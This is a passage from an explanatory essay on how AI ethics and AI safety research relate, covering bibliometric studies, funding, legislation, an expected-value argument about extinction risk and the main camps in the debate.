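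So the gap between the fields is real but moderate. Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields. But the figure was still 52.9% when the field labels were shuffled, so most of this dependence comes from the shape of the network, in which a few prolific authors connect almost everyone, whatever their subject.

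Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied how AI safety and AI ethics papers discuss each other's field. They used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to score 3,536 papers, and checked all the unusual cases and a sample of the rest themselves. The model classed 95.4% as disengaged, meaning they neither discussed the other field in any depth nor combined its concerns with their own. Of the remaining 163, 72 placed the two sets of concerns side by side, 59 connected them and 32 attacked the other field. Such attacks appeared in 1.5% of ethics papers and 0.3% of safety papers.

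The 95.4% figure makes the divide between the fields look worse than it is, because it counts as disengaged both papers that mention the other field only in passing and papers that have no reason to discuss ethics research, such as tests of how well an image classifier works in fog. Of the 59 papers that connect the fields, about three in ten dealt with moral reasoning, compared with one in ten of the disengaged papers, and none dealt with making models robust to attack. Researchers from the two fields seem to engage with each other mostly on whose values an AI system should follow.

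Neither study shows that either field takes anything away from the other. Two groups that never meet might compete for the same grants, or they might have separate funding and no effect on each other.

### Money and law

Direct evidence on funding is thin. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists funding and regulators' attention among the questions that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments leave open. Some of the money clearly comes from separate donors. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which has long worried about extinction, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in early 2025. That October, the MacArthur Foundation, the Omidyar Network and eight other funders promised $500 million over five years for Humanity AI, a programme on subjects such as democracy, work and education. The sums cover different periods and purposes, so they don't show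 which cause gets more. But the separate sources of funding do suggest that money withheld from extinction research wouldn't automatically go to data workers.

Critics also say that talk of extinction makes AI look powerful and so attracts investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid development that followed made people worry about extinction. The paper also suggests that more investment might not distract anyone from present harms, because companies have their own reasons to care about harms that damage their brands.

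Legislators can deal with both present harms and catastrophic risk. California's rules against discrimination by hiring software took effect on 1 October 2025, two days after the governor signed the state's law on catastrophic risk. The EU covered both in a single act. In Britain, however, a House of Lords committee called fears for humanity's existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

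The best evidence that work on present harms competes with work on catastrophic risk comes from single organisations with a fixed staff. Britain's AI Security Institute stopped focusing on bias when ministers turned it towards security, and the International AI Safety Report dropped its sections on bias and privacy to concentrate on newer risks. Extinction was not the only risk they kept, since both still covered cybercrime and fraud. But a team of limited size has to leave some subjects out, whatever the public thinks of them.

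### Comparing lives saved

When an organisation does have to choose, some people argue that extinction should come first even if it is very unlikely. Suppose a charity can pay for one of two projects. The first will certainly save 1,000 lives. The second will cut the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10 million. With 8 billion people alive, the second saves this many lives in expectation:

8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 800

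The first project saves more lives in expectation if only people alive today count. But extinction would also prevent future people from existing. If they count too, the two projects are equal when present and future people total 10 billion. That requires only 2 billion future people, or about 15 years of births at the present rate of roughly 130 million a year. With 100 trillion future people, the second project would save 10 million lives in expectation.

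The argument needs five premises:

1. People should choose the option that saves the most lives in expectation.
2. Future people's lives matter as much as those of people alive now.
3. If people never come to exist, that is a loss comparable to death.
4. Somebody can tell that the project really cuts the risk by 1 in 10 million.
5. If humanity survives this danger, it will last long enough for many more people to live.

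Many critics accept the second premise and reject the third. They think it is wrong to bury nuclear waste where it will poison people in 500 years, because those people will exist and suffer, but that nobody suffers from never having been born. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in the 1970s that morality favours making people happy and is neutral about making happy people. On that view, the second project is still worth 800 lives, so it is the worse choice.

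Others reject the first premise. The second project has only a 1 in 10 million chance of making a difference, and a rule that always prefers tiny chances of enormous gains would let almost any claim of a large enough gain outweigh a certain rescue. The rule also ignores what people owe each other. A company that has cheated its data workers out of their wages must still pay them, even if the money would do more good in extinction research.

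The fourth premise is fragile because a safety project can backfire, for example by making a dangerous model more useful. If the charity thinks its project has a 55% chance of cutting the risk by 1 in 10 million and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected number of lives saved among people now alive falls from 800 to 80.

David Thorstad, another philosopher, has shown how much depends on the fifth. If other dangers are likely to kill everyone soon, surviving this one gains little. The table assumes 130 million births a year and a constant yearly risk of extinction from all other causes.

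| Later risk per year | Expected further years | Future births | Lives saved, including present people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 10 | 1.3 billion | 930 |
| 1% | About 100 | 13 billion | 2,100 |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 130 billion | 13,800 |

The reversal therefore holds even under fairly pessimistic assumptions, but the enormous totals some writers quote are right only if the future is both long and safe.

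People who think extinction is likely can argue for preventing it without counting future generations. If a project could cut the risk by 1 in 1,000, it would save 8 million present lives in expectation. They and their critics then disagree mainly about facts, namely how likely extinction is and whether anyone knows how to prevent it. The comparison with 1,000 certain lives also favours the critics, because most of the disputed harms deprive people of money, work or privacy rather than their lives.

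### The camps since September 2026

McQue (2026) described the public dispute as one among many competing voices and ideologies rather than two opposing sides, in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, published the month Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. Four positions concern how present harms relate to catastrophic ones.

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts extinction first. He says time is running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity, according to NPR's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*. Someone who believes this doesn't need the argument about future generations, or a theory of how small harms accumulate, to prioritise extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, made a similar distinction in 2023 when he said that his concerns were different from Timnit Gebru's, which he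 did not consider "existentially serious".

Gebru, a former Google researcher, and Émile Torres reject that ranking. In a 2024 article they argued that the race to build artificial general intelligence grew out of ideologies with roots in eugenics, and that talk of future threats obscures harm companies are already doing. They want developers to build systems for specific, well-defined tasks, which people can test properly. They can hold this view without thinking the companies' most ambitious projects are safe. Torres signed November's statement against Anthropic alongside Soares, although the two disagree about why the company is dangerous.

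Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out a third position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change almost everything because factories and offices had to reorganise around it. They expect the main dangers to be familiar ones such as discrimination, worse working conditions and concentrated power, and they would prepare for accidents and misuse by making society more resilient. Claude's fast-growing role in Anthropic's own research is a problem for this view because it shows that at least one organisation has reorganised very quickly, though hospitals and government offices may still take much longer.

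Kasirzadeh, Gyevnár, Roytburg and Miller all want researchers to address present harms and catastrophic risks together. Roytburg and Miller suggest, for example, a test that a model passes only if it resists attempts to get round its safeguards and treats groups fairly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh more cautiously recommend joint work on problems the fields already share, and accept that the two communities may stay separate and keep different values. Their position is easier to defend, because safety and ethics researchers can use the same method to remove a phone number and a weapon recipe without agreeing on which matters more.

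Political alliances follow these lines only loosely. Justen notes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren ended up on the same side of an AI bill. Specialists don't divide neatly either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three risks, out of 24, that worried them most for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8% and the centralisation of power second with 23.5%, compared with the 12.5% each risk would have got if the experts had chosen at random.
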